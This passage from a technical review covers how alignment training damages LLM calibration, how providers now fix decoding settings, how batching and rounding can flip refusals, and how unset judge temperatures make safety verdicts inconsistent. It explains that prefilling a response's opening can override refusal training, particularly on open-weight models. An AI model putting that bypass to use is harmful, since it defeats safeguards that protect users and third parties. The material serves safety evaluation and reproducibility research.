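A single temperature fitted on questions similar to the test questions brought the ECE of all four models below 0.06 and beat CALM on each, so the weights of these aligned models still held usable confidence information. A single temperature fitted on general data left two of the models worse calibrated than no correction did, evidently because exam questions and instruction following need different temperatures.

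CALM transferred better on three of the four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by about 8 points. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than either paper suggests. The two teams share members and tested the same four models on largely the same collections of questions. But for the Llama model, with training and test questions from the same source, calibration-aware fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.024 in the 2025 paper and 0.241 in the 2026 paper, while the ECE with a single temperature fell from 0.113 to 0.022. The results evidently depend heavily on the details of fitting and training.

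### Which stage of training does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) that instruction tuning damaged calibration more than reinforcement learning did. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions. Calibration worsened more with Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had written from 175 seed tasks, than with a more varied set that volunteers had written. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on the Alpaca model did no significant further harm.

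The setup of that comparison favours reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and they had already found that it limits the damage from instruction tuning. The Alpaca model was also poorly calibrated before reinforcement learning.

Later work attributes more of the loss of calibration to preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

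Their explanation is that the ordinary training loss rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, but on questions like this the answer is right 60% of the time. Its expected loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the only alternative is right the other 40% of the time, the expected reward at probability p is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is right only 60% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that many benchmarks have the same flaw, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

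The combined effect of all the stages can be large. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and aligned models 22,267 factual questions, always with greedy decoding. ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 in Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from at most 0.5% of questions in the base models to between 2.5% and 9.3% in the aligned models.

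The aligned models also saw their questions in a chat format, so the team repeated the test on three pairs without it.

| Confident wrong answers | Base model | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but by these counts only 15% to 51% of it remained without the chat format. The format probably has this effect because training taught the models to respond to it, so the weights are involved either way. But a model with the same weights can be much better or worse calibrated depending on how the prompt is laid out.

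### Agreement over meanings

Token probabilities are hard to use as a measure of confidence on open questions because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues instead drew 50 answers per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

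Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Pre-training doesn't explicitly target this calibration. The proposed reason is that a model can correct its confidence in "Paris" during training only if it can predict, before writing, how often it will answer "Paris" in any wording. Many of the aligned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence.

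Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, which fits the theory because a model can't easily predict the result of a calculation before doing it. They became underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. The weights hadn't changed, so this loss came entirely from the style of answer the prompt requested.

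Adjusting the temperature can also repair agreement over meanings, at least on short factual questions. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for each of three aligned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fitted temperatures improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, compared with the fixed temperatures used in earlier work. They also beat ATS, which Lamb and colleagues say overfits to filler words. This doesn't quite contradict Xie and colleagues, who averaged token probabilities and didn't test agreement over meanings.

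A fixed low temperature can hide differences in confidence that are present in the weights. Suppose a model gives its main answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.90 on another. At T = 0.5, ten samples all agree 99.9% of the time on the first question and 88% of the time on the second, so they rarely show which answer is less certain. At T = 1, they all agree 90% of the time on the first and 35% on the second.

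Huang and colleagues' strongest evidence that the information is gone comes from redrawing each confident wrong answer ten times. In 68.4% of cases, the aligned model kept giving the same wrong answer. A measure of disagreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51, close to guessing, for aligned ones. However, they redrew the answers at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, which leaves only one candidate whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.9. Most tokens in an answer with an average confidence of 0.95 meet that threshold, so the decoder forced much of the repetition. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation would show how much uncertainty the weights still contain.

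Training can also directly target agreement among a model's samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for correct answers and for samples that agree more when they are correct.

### Confidence in words

Temperature barely affects stated confidence, so correcting that confidence takes a different method. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model was nearly calibrated at stated confidences below 50%, but its forecasts at 93% confidence came true only 70% of the time. The researchers trained a readout on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would be correct. The table also includes two general-purpose models from the GLM family.

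| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, readout | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The readout was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, but the stated confidence was not corrected in this way. In the forecasting model, both were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so the stated confidence contained as much information as the readout but on the wrong scale. In GLM-4.5-Air, however, the activations contained more information than the stated confidence. The activations in GLM-4.7-Flash also had an advantage, but it was no longer clear once the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

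Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison on competition mathematics. They took a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence and adjusted its stated numbers to fit known results. Its ECE was then 0.125, lower than the readout's 0.143. The readout was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

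## Who controls decoding in a deployed system?

Whoever runs a model controls its decoding. People who download an open-weight model can set any temperature, write their own decoding rule or attach a guided decoder, but users of a model that runs on a provider's servers can change only the settings the provider offers. Anthropic and Google withdrew the sampling settings from new models in 2026, and OpenAI doesn't accept them when its GPT-6 models reason before answering.

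When a provider fixes the decoding settings, its safety tests at those settings apply to every customer. A developer that releases weights can't know which settings people will use, so a test at one setting covers only some users.

### Which settings customers can still change

Tamba's *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that requests to Opus 4.7 and later models fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default, though requests that state the default still work. The change began with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Anthropic extended it to Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October (*Release notes*, 2026).

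| Provider | Models | A custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 | Causes an error |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Works |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Has no effect |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Not allowed |

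The second row is an inference from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which warns that text from these older models may lack its watermark at non-default settings.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers must also remove requests for token probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't compute these models' confidence from those probabilities, and have to rely on the confidence the models state or on agreement between repeated answers.

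Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for decoding settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation, reports that Google withdrew the settings on 21 July. For Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists a fixed temperature, a fixed top-p of 0.95 and a limit of one answer per request.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own servers return an error. Someone who compared refusals at T = 0 and T = 1 on Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, or on Gemini 3.6 Flash, would unknowingly run the same setting twice and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

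None of these companies explains in its guides why it fixes the settings. Anthropic recommends steering the model with prompts, and notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical answers. OpenAI's restriction applies only when the model reasons, so it may be related to how the chain of thought is sampled.

Watermarking is another possible motive for fixing the settings. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key estimate whether a model wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces the usual source of random numbers with one that depends on the key and the preceding few words. A custom temperature can weaken the pattern on the older models, and if the same is true of newer ones, fixed settings would help. But Anthropic withdrew the settings four months before it announced the watermark, and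 it attributes only the watermark to the EU's AI Act.

### Who writes the first words?

Some providers used to let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic recommended it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for skipping preambles or enforcing a format. Anthropic removed prefilling with Opus 4.6. In its current guide, it suggests alternatives, such as instructions in the system prompt, but doesn't explain the removal. Google also requires developers to remove prefilled text from requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

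Refusal in many chat models depends heavily on how the response begins, so whoever writes the opening can override some of the model's alignment. Providers can prevent this on hosted models by removing prefill, but anyone running an open-weight model can still write the opening. Training that makes refusal depend less on the opening is therefore especially valuable for models whose weights are public.

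The removal also makes some safety research harder to repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4, often continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026. Outside researchers can still apply for access to it, but they can't run the same test on Anthropic's current models through the ordinary service.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

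Even an operator who can set the temperature to 0 doesn't fully control the output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that answers at that setting are mostly deterministic but can still vary slightly. Thinking Machines found that most of this variation comes from batching, which can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

In exact arithmetic the order wouldn't matter, but computers round the result of each step. A common 16-bit number format, for example, can't represent 2,049, because between 2,048 and 4,096 it has room only for even numbers. If the computer rounds to this format after every addition, then

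(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

The resulting changes in the logits are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied. If the logit of a refusing first token is 0.001 above that of a complying one, and rounding reduces this gap by 0.002, greedy decoding switches from refusing to complying. The probability of refusing when sampling at T = 1 falls only from 0.50025 to 0.49975. If the model instead refuses 97% of the time at T = 1, the gap is 3.48, so a shift of 0.002 doesn't change the greedy choice.

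### How often does batching change a refusal?

Kadadekar (2026) measured how batching affects model answers under greedy decoding in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper. The first experiment scored 31,410 answers from three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, mainly varying the number of requests in a batch from 1 to 32. Safety labels assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on questions that tested capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning.

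Later checks undermined the gap as evidence that batching affects safety more than other behaviour. A reviewer read 63 answers whose labels seemed to have changed and judged only 17 of the changes to be real. In most of the others, something like a reworded refusal had changed the scorer's label. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one answer in 600, which is close to the uncorrected rate for capabilities. The corrected rate is uncertain because only one person did the review.

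In a larger experiment with 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, with no detectable relation to the type of alignment training. Answers changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. These figures come from automatic scoring, so the true rates may be lower.

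How often a model's text changed at all was the best predictor of its safety changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is built in, because a safety label can't change unless the text does. This predictor is still useful because an operator can compare texts without judging whether they are safe.

Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share a batch, and found no overall effect. However, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, much larger than the changes in the other experiments. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 became less safe. That pattern is worth testing on a larger scale, especially because Kadadekar could confirm that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases.

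Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier, with and without it, on the same hardware. Standard computation changed 22 labels and 25 texts, while batch-invariant computation changed none. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the changes in this setup, but the test covered only three small models and one piece of server software, vLLM.

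Making answers repeatable doesn't make them safer. If two tokens are nearly tied and the fixed order of addition happens to put the compliant one ahead, greedy decoding will pick it every time.

### When the judge's temperature is left unset

Most studies of refusal use judge models to label answers, and these judges have decoding settings too. Tamba examined aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluation from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Answers near the boundary between passing and failing got different verdicts in identical runs. For some of them, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, so a single verdict on those answers is little better than chance.

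Setting the temperature to 0, so that the judge could pick only its top-ranked token, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. One or two of seven borderline answers still got inconsistent verdicts, though these seven answers can't show how common this is across a whole benchmark. Temperature 0 isn't available on newer Claude models.

Leaving the temperature unset can also have different effects on different models. Moonshot AI's default is 0.6 for its Kimi K2 models, 1 for their reasoning versions and 0 for an older family. If a tool never sets the temperature, switching its judge from one of these groups to another would also change the temperature the judge runs at.

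*Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at T = 0 but as little as 70% at T = 1. Average scores can be much steadier. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for the same answer rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but the correlation between average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The intended levels were far apart (−3, 0 and +3), which made the ranking fairly easy to preserve.

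A calculation shows why a benchmark average can be reliable when individual verdicts aren't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are coin tosses for the judge and the rest always get the same verdict. The judge's randomness then gives the overall pass rate a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1000 = 0.35 percentage points

That is small enough for many comparisons between models, but if a release depends on passing each of a few critical tests, one random verdict could decide the outcome. If the judge classifies an answer correctly 80% of the time, taking the majority of five verdicts would cut the error rate from 20% to 6%. This doesn't help when the judge is evenly split on an answer, so Tamba is right to recommend reporting the judge's disagreement alongside the score.

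### What a safety result needs to specify

A safety result applies to particular weights under particular decoding settings. If a developer reports that a model refused 99% of harmful prompts, the figure could come from one greedy answer per prompt or from a hundred samples per prompt at temperature 1. A system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, therefore needs to give the temperature, the truncation rule, the number of samples per prompt, and the judge and its settings.

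Reasoning effort belongs on that list too. The default effort is high for Opus 5 but medium for Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Comparing the two models without setting the effort would change both the weights and the effort, so a difference in refusals could come from either.

On some hosted models, a refusal may come from a separate safety classifier rather than from the main model's weights or decoding. Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers that can decline a request, and a customer can have declined requests sent automatically to another model. An evaluator who counts only the final answers would then be measuring a combination of systems. Anthropic's servers mark the requests that a classifier declined, so the evaluator can separate those refusals from the main model's own.

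Repeated sampling also reveals less about a model if the samples aren't independent. A watermark that uses the preceding words to choose the next one could make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. A hundred answers would then reveal fewer rare failures than the formula for independent draws predicts. Anthropic's explanation of its watermark doesn't cover repeated prompts, so testers would have to measure the effect or run their tests without the watermark.

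Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the deployed system will use. A provider can do that for its own service. A developer who releases open weights can instead report results across a range of likely settings, since Larsen's flip rates show how much one model's consistency can depend on temperature.

Fixed settings also mean that customers can no longer switch to greedy decoding to suppress a model's occasional failures to refuse. They have to use other safety measures, such as a stricter prompt or an output filter.
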